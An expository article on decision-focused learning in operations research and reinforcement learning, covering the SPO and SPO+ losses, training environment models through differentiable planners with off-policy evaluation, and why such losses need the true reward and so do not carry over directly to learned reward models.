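# Why decision losses for learned environment models do not carry over directly to learned reward models

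## What is a decision loss, and what must be known to compute it?

Decision-focused learning trains a predictive model by scoring the decisions made from its predictions. Ordinary training scores the model by the distance between its predictions and the measured values. With a decision-focused score, a large prediction error adds nothing to the loss if it leaves the decision unchanged, while a small error can add a lot if it leads to a much worse decision.

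Operations researchers developed decision losses for routing, inventory and portfolio problems, in which a forecast supplies the numbers for an optimization program. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions over time, have since used them to train models of how an environment behaves. Reward models, which represent what is worth achieving, seem the obvious next candidate, but are harder to train this way because measuring how bad a decision was requires knowing the objective it is judged by.

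### Choosing actions over time

The standard formal model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. At each step, an agent observes the current state s and takes an action a. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the reward function R gives a numerical reward for the step. A policy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, and planning means computing one from P and R.

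Much of the planning literature minimises cost, whereas reinforcement learning maximises reward. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) point out in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that negating the reward function turns one problem into the other. Everything below about costs therefore holds for rewards with the sign reversed.

In most applications, P has to be estimated from data. An environment model is a learned estimate of these transition probabilities. The simplest estimate is the number of times action a in state s led to s′, divided by the number of times the agent tried a in s. A reward model is a learned estimate of R. Moerland and colleagues treat the reward function as technically part of the model but set it aside as easier to learn, since it adds only one more number to predict. Their judgement depends on having data in which each record includes the reward along with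 the state, action and next state.

Planning in an MDP can be written as a linear program, which helps with decision losses. Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, describe a policy by its occupancy measure y(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The policy's expected return is the sum of R(s, a) · y(s, a) over all states and actions. The rewards are the coefficients of the objective, and the transition probabilities determine which occupancy measures a policy can achieve. An error in a reward model therefore distorts the objective, whereas an error in an environment model distorts the constraints. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as minutes spent or people disturbed, the expected return is the same weighted sum of the policy's feature counts (the expected total of each feature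 when an agent follows the policy).

### Predict, then optimize

*Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) considers a one-step decision problem. A decision-maker chooses a decision w from a known set S of feasible decisions to minimize the total cost c · w. The cost vector c is unknown at the time of the decision, but the decision-maker has features x that carry information about it. A prediction model turns x into a predicted cost vector ĉ, and an optimization routine finds the best decision for ĉ. In a road network, for example, c holds the travel time of every road, x holds the weather and the hour, and w marks the roads that the vehicle takes.

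Two-stage learning is the straightforward way to build such a system. It first fits the prediction model to past data by minimising a prediction loss, typically squared error, and then connects the model to the optimizer. The fitting ignores how the optimizer will use the predictions. This approach is sound if the predictions are perfect, but *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary et al., 2023) stresses that no real model predicts every sample without error, and that the model with the least prediction error is generally not the one with the least decision error.

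Both training methods use the same pairs (x₁, c₁), …, (xₙ, cₙ) of past features and corresponding costs. A navigation company can assemble such pairs because, by evening, it knows how long each road took to drive that morning.

### The loss, and where the true cost enters it

Write d(c) for the decision that minimises cost when the cost vector is c. The decision loss of Elmachtoub and Grigas, which they named the Smart Predict-then-Optimize or SPO loss, is

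ℓ(ĉ, c) = c · d(ĉ) − c · d(c).

The regret of acting on the predicted costs ĉ is the true cost of the decision that looks best under ĉ, minus the true cost of the decision that is actually best.

The prediction appears once in this formula, and only to select a decision. The true cost vector appears three times:

1. in c · d(ĉ), where it prices the decision taken;
2. inside d(c), where it determines which decision would have been best;
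3. in front of d(c), where it prices that best decision.

Training does not need the second and third appearances of c, which are both in the term c · d(c). Liu (2026) observes in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial for operations researchers, that this term does not depend on the prediction, so a training procedure may drop it and minimise the average of c · d(ĉ) alone. The first appearance has to stay, because replacing it with ĉ would give ĉ · d(ĉ), the predicted cost of the decision, which training could reduce just by making the model predict low costs for everything.

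A decision loss needs a rule for choosing among tied decisions. If the model predicts zero cost for everything, every feasible decision is optimal under the prediction, and a rule that picks the best of them would score the model as if it had found the best decision. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore also define an "unambiguous" version that assumes the worst of the tied decisions. In a three-observation example from *Decision-focused predictions via pessimistic bilevel optimization* (Bucarey López, Calderón and colleagues, 2023), the all-zero model has a regret of zero under the best-case rule and an average regret of 10/3 under the worst-case rule.

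### Three routes

For example, a delivery robot can take one of three routes through a hospital, and each route takes some minutes and disturbs some patients. In the true objective, each minute has a weight of 1 and each disturbance has a weight of 4. Two learned models have the right weight for minutes but the wrong one for disturbances.

| Route | Minutes | Disturbances | True cost, weights (1, 4) | Predicted cost, weights (1, 2.9) | Predicted cost, weights (1, 9) |
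|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | **10** | 10 | **10** |
| B | 4 | 3 | 16 | 12.7 | 31 |
| C | 7 | 1 | 11 | **9.9** | 16 |

Route A has the lowest true cost, 10. With the first model's weights, (1, 2.9), the planner picks C, whose true cost is 11, so the regret is 11 − 10 = 1. With the second model's weights, (1, 9), it picks A, and the regret is 0. But the second model's weight for disturbances is off by 5, compared with 1.1 for the first, and its squared error over the three route costs is 250, compared with 12.1. Choosing between the models by prediction loss would therefore select the first, even though it leads the robot to take a worse route.

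With the weight for minutes fixed at 1, the planner's choice depends on the weight for disturbances. It picks B when that weight is below 1.5, C when it is between 1.5 and 3, and A when it is above 3. Under the true costs, these choices have regrets of 6, 1 and 0. The decision loss therefore depends only on which of the three ranges the learned weight falls in.

### Cones of equivalent predictions

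Liu describes the general geometry behind the staircase. When S is a polyhedron, some corner of it is always an optimal decision. Each corner is optimal for a set of cost vectors that forms a cone, a wedge that starts at the origin and widens outward. Together the cones fill the space of cost vectors. In the hospital example, the vectors are pairs of weights, and the positive ones fall into three wedges, separated by the rays on which a disturbance counts 1.5 times and 3 times as much as a minute. The true weights (1, 4) and the learned weights (1, 9) both lie in the wedge for route A, while (1, 2.9) lies just outside it. Liu calls predictions in the same cone decision-equivalent because they lead to the same optimal decision.

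A perfect prediction lies in the same cone as the true cost vector, so zero prediction error gives zero decision loss. But a model can have zero decision loss on a whole data set without predicting every cost vector correctly. Bucarey López and colleagues give an example with two observations, where a decision is any point of the unit square. One observation has feature 1 and costs (−1, −2), and the other has feature −1 and costs (1, 1). A linear model without an intercept must predict opposite vectors for the two, so it cannot reproduce both cost vectors. The model that predicts (−1, −1) and (1, 1) still leads to the best decision for both observations.

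Multiplying the prediction ĉ by a positive number doesn't change the loss either, because ĉ stays on the same ray from the origin and therefore in the same cone. The robot takes the same corridor with weights (2, 18) as with (1, 9). Rescaling the true cost c does change the loss, because the loss is measured in the units of c. If a minute really counted as 10 and a disturbance as 40, the mistaken choice of C would have a regret of 10.

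The loss can also change when the true and predicted vectors are swapped, whereas a distance would stay the same. If (1, 2.9) were the truth and (1, 4) the prediction, the planner would pick A at a true cost of 10 when C was available at 9.9. The regret would be 0.1, compared with 1 in the original arrangement. Computing the loss therefore requires knowing which vector is the true one.

Prediction error still limits the regret. Under the predicted costs, the chosen decision has no higher a cost than the truly best one, and from this Liu derives that the regret is at most (c − ĉ) · (d(ĉ) − d(c)), the error in the costs multiplied by the change in the decision. For the weights (1, 2.9), this bound is 1.1 and the actual regret is 1. Accurate predictions are therefore sufficient for low regret but not always necessary.

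Within a cone, nothing in the loss ties a prediction to the quantity it is supposed to estimate. *DFF* (2025) argues that decision-focused training on limited data can make predictions lose their physical meaning, and proposes fine-tuning an existing predictor while keeping its output within a fixed distance of the original. A disturbance weight of 9 does no harm when choosing among these three routes, but it is wrong by more than a factor of two as a measure of how much a disturbed patient matters.

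### A flat loss and its surrogates

Regret is hard to train on because it changes in steps. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts their parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, and on a flat step no direction lowers it. Moving the disturbance weight from 2.9 to 2.95 leaves the regret at 1, and the regret drops only when the weight reaches 3. Zhao and colleagues note that in MDPs, too, regret changes only when the optimal policy switches. Searching directly for the best model is also hard. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that counting errors in a two-class classification problem is a special case of their loss, and minimising that count is already NP-hard in many cases. Bucarey López and colleagues show that deciding whether a linear model can achieve a given average regret is NP-complete.

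The usual remedy is a surrogate, a better-behaved function that stands in for the decision loss during training. The best-known one is the SPO+ loss of Elmachtoub and Grigas:

ℓ₊(ĉ, c) = max over w in S of (c − 2ĉ) · w + 2ĉ · d(c) − c · d(c).

They derive it from the decision loss in steps that never lower its value. All decisions that are optimal under ĉ have the same predicted cost, so they can subtract a multiple α of that cost inside the maximum and add it back outside. Next they take the maximum over every feasible decision, not just those optimal under ĉ. They then set α to 2. Finally, they replace the predicted cost of the decision chosen under ĉ with the predicted cost of d(c), which cannot be lower. The result is an upper bound on the decision loss. It is convex in ĉ, so as a function of the prediction it has no false minima where gradient methods could get stuck.

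For the hospital, with the weight for minutes fixed at 1 and the weight for disturbances written v, the SPO+ loss is the largest of 0, 7 − 2v and 18 − 6v. At v = 2.9 the loss is 1.2, slightly above the true regret of 1, and its slope there is negative, so gradient descent raises v. The loss reaches zero only at v = 3.5, half a unit past the point where the decision becomes right, so training keeps raising v after the decision is right. Unlike regret, SPO+ also depends on the scale of the prediction. If the harmless prediction (1, 9) is shrunk to (0.1, 0.9), the planner still picks A, but SPO+ rises from 0 to 1.8.

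Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimising the expected value of the surrogate loss SPO+ also minimises the expected decision loss if the full distribution of costs is known, the model is unrestricted, the distribution has positive density everywhere and is symmetric about its mean, and the mean cost vector has a single best decision. They also construct cases in which the result fails without symmetry or without continuity. Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, adds bounds showing that a low SPO+ loss on enough data implies, with high probability, a nearly minimal decision loss. With little data and a restricted model, the decision loss of the model SPO+ selects can be far above the minimum. In the three-observation problem of Bucarey López and colleagues, the best straight-line model has an average regret of 1/3, the one that SPO+ selects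 has 1, and ordinary least squares has 4/3. (Least squares does so badly partly because its two lines meet exactly at one observation, where the strict rule for ties counts the worse choice.) SPO+ is still a standard choice, and *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) adopts it for the original reason, that the exact loss is not convex.

SPO+ still requires the true costs. Its slope with respect to the prediction is 2(d(c) − d(2ĉ − c)), so each training step requires both d(c), the best decision under the true costs, and d(2ĉ − c), the best decision under a combination of true and predicted costs. By contrast, the exact loss does not require d(c) once it is reduced to c · d(ĉ).

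### When the exercise pays

There is a good case for least squares when the objective is linear in the unknown costs. The decision then depends only on the average costs given the features, and minimising squared error recovers that average with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Elmachtoub and Grigas acknowledge this and conclude that theory alone cannot rank SPO+ above least squares.

Training on a decision loss helps when the model is too simple for the world. "Smart 'Predict, then Optimize'" gives an example with two roads and 20 observations, in which the roads' costs are curved functions of a single feature. Two straight lines fitted by least squares follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the traveller takes the wrong road over a range of the feature. Lines fitted to the decision loss look nothing like the data but make no wrong choice on any of the 20 points,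 because they only need to cross somewhere between 0.8 and 0.9. In the paper's shortest-path experiments, the benefit of SPO+ generally grew as the linear model became a worse description of the true costs. The linear model trained with SPO+ outperformed random forests, which are much more flexible, even when the true costs were highly nonlinear.

But Liu adds that decision-focused training can learn more slowly than plain regression when the model class contains the truth. Mapping predictions to decisions discards information that would have helped in that case, because all predictions in a cone lead to the same decision.

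### The costs nobody recorded

Liu breaks the evaluation of a decision loss into three steps, each with its own difficulty. The prediction model may be hard to optimize, the solver may be slow and its output may change discontinuously, and the true cost vector c "may not be fully observable". The first two difficulties are computational, and surrogates and faster solvers ease them. The third is a lack of data, which a better solver cannot fix. It also rules out the earlier shortcut of dropping the term c · d(c), which Liu warns is valid only when c is fully observed. If we know only a set that contains c, the cost of the best decision varies with c, so the formula must keep the full regret.

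Most of the literature assumes that the true parameters are available for training. Elmachtoub and Grigas include recorded cost vectors in their framework, and Zhao and colleagues assume a training set that includes the true parameters of each MDP. This is reasonable for the applications studied, because travel times, electricity prices and asset returns all eventually become known, even for roads not taken and assets not bought.

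The hospital case is different because no instrument records how many minutes a disturbance is worth. A clock records the minutes and a sensor could record the disturbances, so the robot's operators can learn everything in the second and third columns of the table. But without the weight on disturbances, they cannot compute the regret of taking route C. The regret is 1 if the true weight is 4, and 0 if it is 2.5, because C is then the right choice.

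## How are learned environment models trained on the decisions they produce?

The true transition probabilities of an environment, such as the chance that a patient will stop taking a medicine next week, are usually unknown. But whoever acts in the environment can record each state, action, next state and reward. A decision loss for an environment model uses these records, instead of the true probabilities, to estimate how much reward the policy planned from the model would have collected. Training adjusts the model to raise that estimate. The value of the best possible policy does not depend on the model, so training can ignore it, as with the SPO loss.

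### From features to a policy

Wang, Perrault and colleagues (2021), in *Learning MDPs from Features*, developed this kind of training for a family of related MDPs, which might represent conservation parks or groups of patients. In each MDP, some parameters, written θ, are unknown, and these can be transition probabilities, rewards or both. Each MDP has features x that correlate with the unknown parameters, as terrain does with the risk of poaching. For the training MDPs, the learner also has trajectories, which are sequences of states, actions and rewards recorded while a rule called the behaviour policy chose the actions. For the test MDPs, it has only the features and must plan without trajectories.

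Training repeats four steps:

1. A predictive model with weights w turns the features into parameters, θ = m_w(x).
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm solves the MDP that has these parameters and returns its optimal policy π*(θ).
3. A formula scores this policy on the recorded trajectories.
4. Gradient ascent changes w to raise the score.

Two-stage learning compares θ directly with the trajectories. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded transitions if transition probabilities are missing, or the squared error between predicted and recorded rewards if rewards are missing.

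A model that fits its data well can still be useless for planning if it is too small to describe everything. *POPCORN* (Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2020) shows this with a puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. An agent can open a door or listen first, and each time it listens it receives two numbers. One is a noisy signal of which door is safe, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The other is unrelated to the doors and has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Explaining both numbers takes four hidden states, but the model has two. Maximum likelihood favours using them for the irrelevant number, because the model can predict it more precisely. Adding the value of the resulting policy to the training objective led to better policies than two-stage learning did.

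### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

The planned policy differs from the behaviour policy, and in a clinic or a wildlife park nobody can simply try it out. Off-policy evaluation estimates the return of one policy from data that another policy generated. The usual technique is importance sampling, which gives more weight to the recorded trajectories that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. For trajectory i up to step t, the weight is

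ρ_it(π) = product over steps t′ ≤ t of π(a_it′ | s_it′) / π_beh(a_it′ | s_it′).

The environment's transition probabilities would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. This makes the method practical because analysts often have both policies but typically can't access the transition probabilities, as *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) points out.

Wang and colleagues use an estimator that Futoma and colleagues had applied to hospital data:

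V(π) = Σ_t γ^t · [Σ_i r_it ρ_it(π)] / [Σ_i ρ_it(π)].

At each step, the estimator takes a weighted average of the recorded rewards r_it. Suppose a robot chose between a corridor and a lift by tossing a coin, and the log holds one run through the corridor with reward 5 and one by lift with reward 1. A new policy takes the corridor with probability 0.9. Dividing the new policy's probabilities by the coin's gives weights of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the corridor and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the lift. Ignoring the discount, the estimate is (1.8 · 5 + 0.2 · 1)/2 = 4.6.

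The formula contains recorded rewards, the behaviour policy and the policy under evaluation. The predicted parameters θ affect the score only by determining the policy under evaluation. Predicting an overly favourable environment therefore doesn't raise the score unless the resulting policy favours actions that earned more reward in the log. Futoma and colleagues explain why a policy should not be evaluated in the model that produced it: a policy that is optimal for a model need not be good in the clinic, since the model is almost certainly wrong in some respect. The policy could be evaluated in a separately learned simulator, but they warn that the bias may be unacceptable in noisy, real settings.

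Importance sampling requires the probabilities with which the behaviour policy chose its actions. These are known in simulations, but Futoma and colleagues had to estimate them for their records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure, using the treatments that similar patients received.

The estimate can also be very noisy. The ratios multiply from step to step, so a few trajectories can end up with nearly all the weight. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) describes an error that grows exponentially with the length of the decision problem. For example, if a log contains 100 trajectories in which someone chose among five actions at random, a deterministic policy agrees with any one trajectory for three steps with probability 1/125, so on average fewer than one of the 100 still has any weight after the third step. Kallus and Uehara (2019),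 in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that long problems are more tractable when the environment is an MDP whose rules stay the same over time, because an estimator can exploit that structure, though the one in *Learning MDPs from Features* does not.

It subtracts a penalty for noise instead. The full score is

Eval(π) = V(π) − λ_ESS / √ESS(π),

where ESS, the effective sample size, is the sum over steps of (Σ_i ρ_it)² / Σ_i ρ_it². At a given step, this ratio equals the number of trajectories if all have the same weight, and falls to 1 if a single trajectory has all of it. Futoma and colleagues introduced the penalty because the plain estimate had unusably high variance on their hospital data. They also barred the policy from actions that clinicians had rarely taken. The score thus favours policies that resemble past behaviour, which the data can evaluate,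 over bolder policies that might be better.

### Differentiating through the planner

To improve the model, training has to know how a small change in the weights w would change the score. The chain rule splits this gradient into three factors:

dEval/dw = (dEval/dπ*) · (dπ*/dθ) · (dθ/dw).

The scoring formula and the recorded data give dEval/dπ*, and ordinary backpropagation through the predictive model gives dθ/dw. The difficult factor is dπ*/dθ, which describes how the optimal policy changes when the MDP changes slightly.

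Wang and colleagues obtain it from the condition that defines an optimum. Let J_θ(π) be the expected return of policy π in the predicted MDP. At the optimal policy, the gradient of J_θ with respect to the policy's parameters is zero. If θ moves a little, the policy has to move so that the gradient stays zero:

∇²_θπ J_θ(π*) + ∇²_π J_θ(π*) · dπ*/dθ = 0,

and therefore

dπ*/dθ = −(∇²_π J_θ(π*))⁻¹ ∇²_θπ J_θ(π*).

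The Hessian ∇²_π J_θ holds the second derivatives of the return with respect to the policy parameters. The matrix ∇²_θπ J_θ measures how the gradient shifts when the MDP changes. This applies the implicit function theorem. *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation* (2021) notes that the theorem needs only the final solution, so any black-box planner will work. Wang and colleagues also derive a version in which J_θ is the mean squared Bellman error. The Bellman error is the gap between a learned value function's estimate for an action and the reward plus discounted future value that the estimate should equal.

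A choice between two actions illustrates the formula. Let θ be the predicted advantage of the first action and p the probability of taking it, and let the planner maximise θp plus τ times the entropy of the choice, a bonus for randomness. The optimum is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ/τ)). The second derivative with respect to p is −τ/(p(1 − p)) and the mixed derivative is 1, so dp/dθ = p(1 − p)/τ. For θ = 1 and τ = 1, this is about 0.2. For θ = 1 and τ = 0.1, the planner almost always takes the first action, and the derivative drops to about 0.0005. As τ goes to zero, the derivative vanishes everywhere except at the tie, θ = 0, because the policy becomes piecewise constant, like the exact regret. Wang and colleagues therefore add this kind of randomness to smooth the policy during training, but any planner can use the trained model.

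In larger problems, J_θ is an average over every trajectory that the policy might produce. Wang and colleagues estimate its second derivatives from 100 trajectories simulated in the predicted MDP, and prove that these estimates are unbiased for the policy-gradient version. This calculation should use the model's predictions, because dπ*/dθ describes how the planner's policy changes with the model. Whether that change is an improvement still depends on the recorded data.

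When a neural network represents the policy, the Hessian has as many rows and columns as the network has weights. Computing it in full would have taken more than a day for 100 passes through the training data. The crudest substitute is a constant multiple of the identity matrix, which contains no information about curvature. A better substitute adds to this a low-rank matrix built from the sampled trajectories. The Woodbury identity then reduces the problem to inverting a matrix with one row per sampled trajectory.

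The final algorithm also keeps some prediction loss, with a weight of 0.1. The off-policy score has many local optima, and the prediction loss helps training avoid getting stuck in them. In tests on one task, small weights usually helped, while large weights made the method more like two-stage learning and sometimes worsened its performance.

Differentiating through a planner also restricts the choice of planner and model. *DT²* (2026) cites this restriction as a reason to instead train an environment model to rank a given set of candidate policies correctly. Most decision-focused methods require only that the model's optimal policy be good.

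### Three synthetic tasks

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three synthetic tasks. Each experiment used 7 training MDPs, 1 validation MDP and 2 test MDPs, with 100 trajectories for each. They averaged the results over 30 independent runs. The trajectories came either from random actions or from a near-optimal policy. They deliberately made the features poor by using a random neural network to scramble the true parameters into 16 numbers and then adding heavy noise.

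- **Gridworld.** An agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid to a safe corner worth about 5. A fifth of the cells in between are cliffs, worth about −10, and the rest are worth about 0. The missing parameters are the rewards of the cells.
- **Snare finding.** A ranger visits one of 20 sites at each step, earning 1 for removing a snare and −1 otherwise. The missing parameters are the probabilities that poachers will place a snare at each site.
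- **Tuberculosis.** A health worker visits one of five patients each day for 30 days, and the reward is the number of patients taking their medicine. The missing parameters are the transition probabilities between taking it and not taking it.

In the snare and tuberculosis tasks, the decision-maker sees only the site or patient visited, so the state is a belief about the others. In the tuberculosis task, this belief combines the latest observation with the predicted transition probabilities. The predictions therefore affect the policy's input, but the rewards in the score still come from the log.

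The table gives the off-policy scores on the test MDPs, with standard errors. Higher is better.

| Method | Grid, random data | Grid, near-optimal data | Snare, random data | Snare, near-optimal data | Tuberculosis, random data | Tuberculosis, near-optimal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | −12.0 ± 1.3 | 4.2 ± 0.8 | 0.8 ± 0.3 | 3.7 ± 0.3 | 35.8 ± 1.5 | 38.7 ± 1.6 |
| Policy gradient, identity | −11.7 ± 1.2 | 5.7 ± 0.8 | −0.1 ± 0.3 | 3.6 ± 0.3 | 38.4 ± 1.5 | 40.7 ± 1.7 |
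| Bellman, identity | −9.6 ± 1.4 | 4.6 ± 0.7 | 0.7 ± 0.4 | 3.6 ± 0.3 | 39.1 ± 1.7 | 40.8 ± 1.7 |
| Policy gradient, low-rank | −11.2 ± 1.2 | 5.5 ± 0.8 | 1.2 ± 0.4 | 4.8 ± 0.3 | 38.4 ± 1.5 | 40.8 ± 1.7 |
| Bellman, low-rank | −11.3 ± 1.4 | 4.8 ± 0.8 | 1.5 ± 0.4 | 4.3 ± 0.3 | 38.6 ± 1.6 | 41.1 ± 1.7 |

Both low-rank versions beat two-stage learning in every column. The clearest gain is in the snare task with near-optimal data, where the policy-gradient version scored 4.8 and two-stage learning scored 3.7. In the gridworld, the gains are about as large as the standard errors. The standard errors are also large in the tuberculosis task, mainly because the synthetic patients differ widely between runs.

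The identity approximation was unreliable. In the snare task, it scored worse than two-stage learning in all four comparisons, though only one gap was large (−0.1 against 0.8). But it had the best scores in both sets of gridworld results. Wang and colleagues suspect that its noisier gradients sometimes help training escape a local optimum.

With random data in the snare task, two-stage learning had a low prediction loss and a high decision score on the training parks but did poorly on new ones. The advantage of decision-focused training in this setting was that its model generalised better. All the scores in the table are estimated from held-out trajectories, so they include the errors of off-policy evaluation.

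The gridworld is the most relevant to learned rewards because the model trained there is a reward model. It predicts the reward for stepping on a cell from the cell's features, and it is trained using a score of the decisions it produces. That score can be computed from recorded rewards, because the trajectories from the training grids include the reward the agent received at every step. The model has to predict rewards only for new grids. A decision loss can therefore train a reward model in the same way as an environment model, if the training data include the true rewards.

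### Calls to mothers in India

Results on synthetic tasks do not establish whether the gain holds for real people. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, and its health workers can phone only a few of them each week to keep them listening. The planner models each woman as a small MDP with two states, engaged and not engaged, and two actions, call and no call. It ranks the women by the Whittle index, which measures how much a call adds, and the health workers call the highest-ranked women.

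*Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2022) made this ranking differentiable by softening the cut-off between women who get a call and women who do not. The computation needed for training then grows linearly with the number of women, rather than exponentially as in earlier methods. On ARMMAN's past data, two-stage learning predicted the transitions best but chose whom to call considerably worse than decision-focused learning did, both on the importance-sampling score used in training and in a simulation built from the data.

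*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 9,000 women in three equal groups. One group received no calls. In each of the other two, health workers called 300 women a week for six weeks, chosen using a two-stage model in one group and a decision-focused model in the other. Engagement normally declines over time, and the researchers added up the weekly losses. Compared with the group without calls, the decision-focused model prevented 560 of these losses, or 31%, and the two-stage model prevented 181, or 10%. The two models had the same architecture and the same budget of calls, so the trial is good evidence that the training objective made a difference.

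The reward in this system is 1 for each week in which a woman listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, according to ARMMAN's call records. Listening is a stand-in for health, and Verma and colleagues tested the link in a separate, larger study. Women whom health workers had called scored higher on whether they were still taking calcium after the birth (0.306 against 0.244, p = 0.04). The difference for iron was weaker (p = 0.10). Training with the decision loss could optimize only for listening. A model trained this way is also fitted to one reward, and *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) addresses models that fail when the reward changes.

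### Planning as a linear program

Zhao and colleagues replaced the Hessian with something smaller. They use the linear program over occupancy measures, where y(s, a) again counts the discounted visits to each state and action:

maximise r_θ · y subject to H_θ y = μ and y ≥ 0.

Here r_θ contains the predicted rewards, H_θ contains the predicted transition probabilities, and μ is the distribution of starting states. Each row of the constraint requires the visits to one state to equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted transitions into it.

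If the process can start in any state, the solution at a corner of the feasible region uses exactly one action per state. Dropping the unused actions leaves a square system, H_B y_B = μ, with one row per state. Differentiating it gives

dy_B/dθ = −H_B⁻¹ (∂H_B/∂θ) y_B.

In an inventory problem with 36 stock levels and 31 order sizes, this requires inverting a 36 × 36 matrix, whereas the earlier approach must handle all 1,116 combinations of state and action.

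In this formula, a small change in the predicted dynamics changes H_B and therefore the visit counts, but a small change in the predicted rewards does not change H_B, and the derivative is zero until the change is large enough to switch the policy. The method therefore gets its training signal from the constraints.

That signal is misleading if it is used simply to maximise r_true · y_θ, the true reward of the predicted visits, because y_θ counts visits in the predicted world that the real environment may not allow. If the policy doesn't change, neither does its real return, so any change in r_true · y_θ comes only from changes in the predicted visits.

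For example, suppose a robot earns 1 for each step in which it is running and 0 once it has broken down permanently. It starts out running, has no choices to make, and has a true probability of 0.5 of continuing to run at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected discounted running time is 1/(1 − 0.9 · 0.5) ≈ 1.82. A model that predicts a probability of 0.9 gives 5.26, and one that predicts 1 gives 10. Training the model to maximise the true reward of predicted visits would therefore push its predicted probability towards 1, even though the robot's behaviour would not improve.

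Zhao and colleagues correct this with an augmented Lagrangian, a loss that adds two terms for violating the true constraints:

L(y_θ) = −r_true · y_θ + (H_true y_θ − μ) · ν* + ρ ‖H_true y_θ − μ‖².

Here ν* is the dual solution of the true linear program, which assigns a value to each constraint. In an MDP, the value for a state is the expected return from that state under the best policy. For each visit to a state that the true dynamics could not have supplied, the linear term adds a penalty equal to that state's value. For the robot with a predicted probability of 0.9, the penalty is 3.44, which reduces the predicted 5.26 to the true 1.82. With the linear term alone, every prediction in this example would have the same loss. The quadratic term makes the losses differ. With ρ = 1, it adds 7.18 for the prediction of 0.9 and nothing for the true probability of 0.5.

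The general proof follows the same lines. Strong duality says that the best achievable return equals μ · ν*. Substituting this gives

L(y_θ) − L(y_true) = Σ y_θ(s, a) · [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)] + ρ ‖H_true y_θ − μ‖²,

where V*(s) is the best return available from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. The bracket is the loss from choosing a worse action, so it is never negative, and neither is the square. The true parameters therefore minimise the loss.

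With this correction, a model that leads to the best policy but gets the visit counts wrong still incurs the quadratic penalty. The robot example shows this happening even though the model's regret is zero. The surrogate thus restores part of the prediction loss that decision-focused learning was meant to drop.

The gradient still jumps when the policy switches. Zhao and colleagues reduce the jumps by solving several versions of the program with randomly mixed constraints and averaging the solutions. They also learn a grouping of similar states during training, which shrinks the matrix further. Their guarantee about the minimum does not automatically extend to the averaged solutions.

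They compared these variants with two-stage learning and with an adaptation of the 2021 approach on three tasks, using ten random seeds. In CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole, mean regret was about 45 for two-stage learning, 24 for the basic linear-programming method, 10 for the older approach and 3 for the version with averaging and grouping. The gains in the 36-state inventory task were modest. With 101 stock levels, the grouped version had a mean regret of 39.2 ± 5.2, compared with 53.8 ± 7.7 for two-stage learning and 44.5 ± 5.8 for the older approach. These ranges are wide, but the grouped version clearly saved time, training in 863 seconds instead of 34,791. In a gridworld with icy patches beside a cliff, the basic method improved only slightly on two-stage learning. The best results tend to come from variants that the proof does not cover.

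The correction needs more information than the recorded trajectories used in 2021. Computing ν* and H_true requires the true transition probabilities and rewards, so the method assumes that both are observed for every training instance. For CartPole, the method relaxes this assumption by estimating the constraints from recorded transitions, but the loss still uses the true reward, which is the cosine of the pole's angle. The rewards in the other two tasks are just as explicit. In the inventory task, the learner has to predict demand, but the selling price and the ordering cost are known constants. In the icy gridworld, each step carries a penalty of 1 and a fall from the cliff carries a penalty of 50.

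## Why does the same loss fail when the reward is what is learned?

For a learned environment model, the decision loss scores the planned policy under the true transition probabilities and a given reward function. For a learned reward model, it has to score the policy under the true reward, which is what the model is supposed to learn.

Let d(P, R) be the policy that a planner computes from transition probabilities P and rewards R, and let V(π; P, R) be the expected return of policy π when P and R hold. A hat marks a learned quantity. The decision loss of an environment model P̂ is

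L(P̂) = V(d(P_true, R); P_true, R) − V(d(P̂, R); P_true, R).

The decision loss of a reward model R̂, with known transition probabilities P, is

L(R̂) = V(d(P, R_true); P, R_true) − V(d(P, R̂); P, R_true).

The two formulas have the same structure. In each, the learned quantity appears once, inside the planner, and the true quantity determines the score. Zhao and colleagues can compute both formulas because they assume a record of the true transitions and rewards.

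Without that record, an operator can still measure the return of a policy planned with a learned environment model, but not of one planned with a learned reward. The environment generates transitions from P_true, so an operator who runs the policy d(P̂, R), or reweights a log of earlier runs, gets states and actions that follow P_true without knowing P_true, and can score them with the given R. Running d(P, R̂) also produces states and actions, and after enough runs the operator knows the policy's occupancy measure y. But the operator still can't compute the policy's return, R_true · y, because further runs don't reveal R_true.

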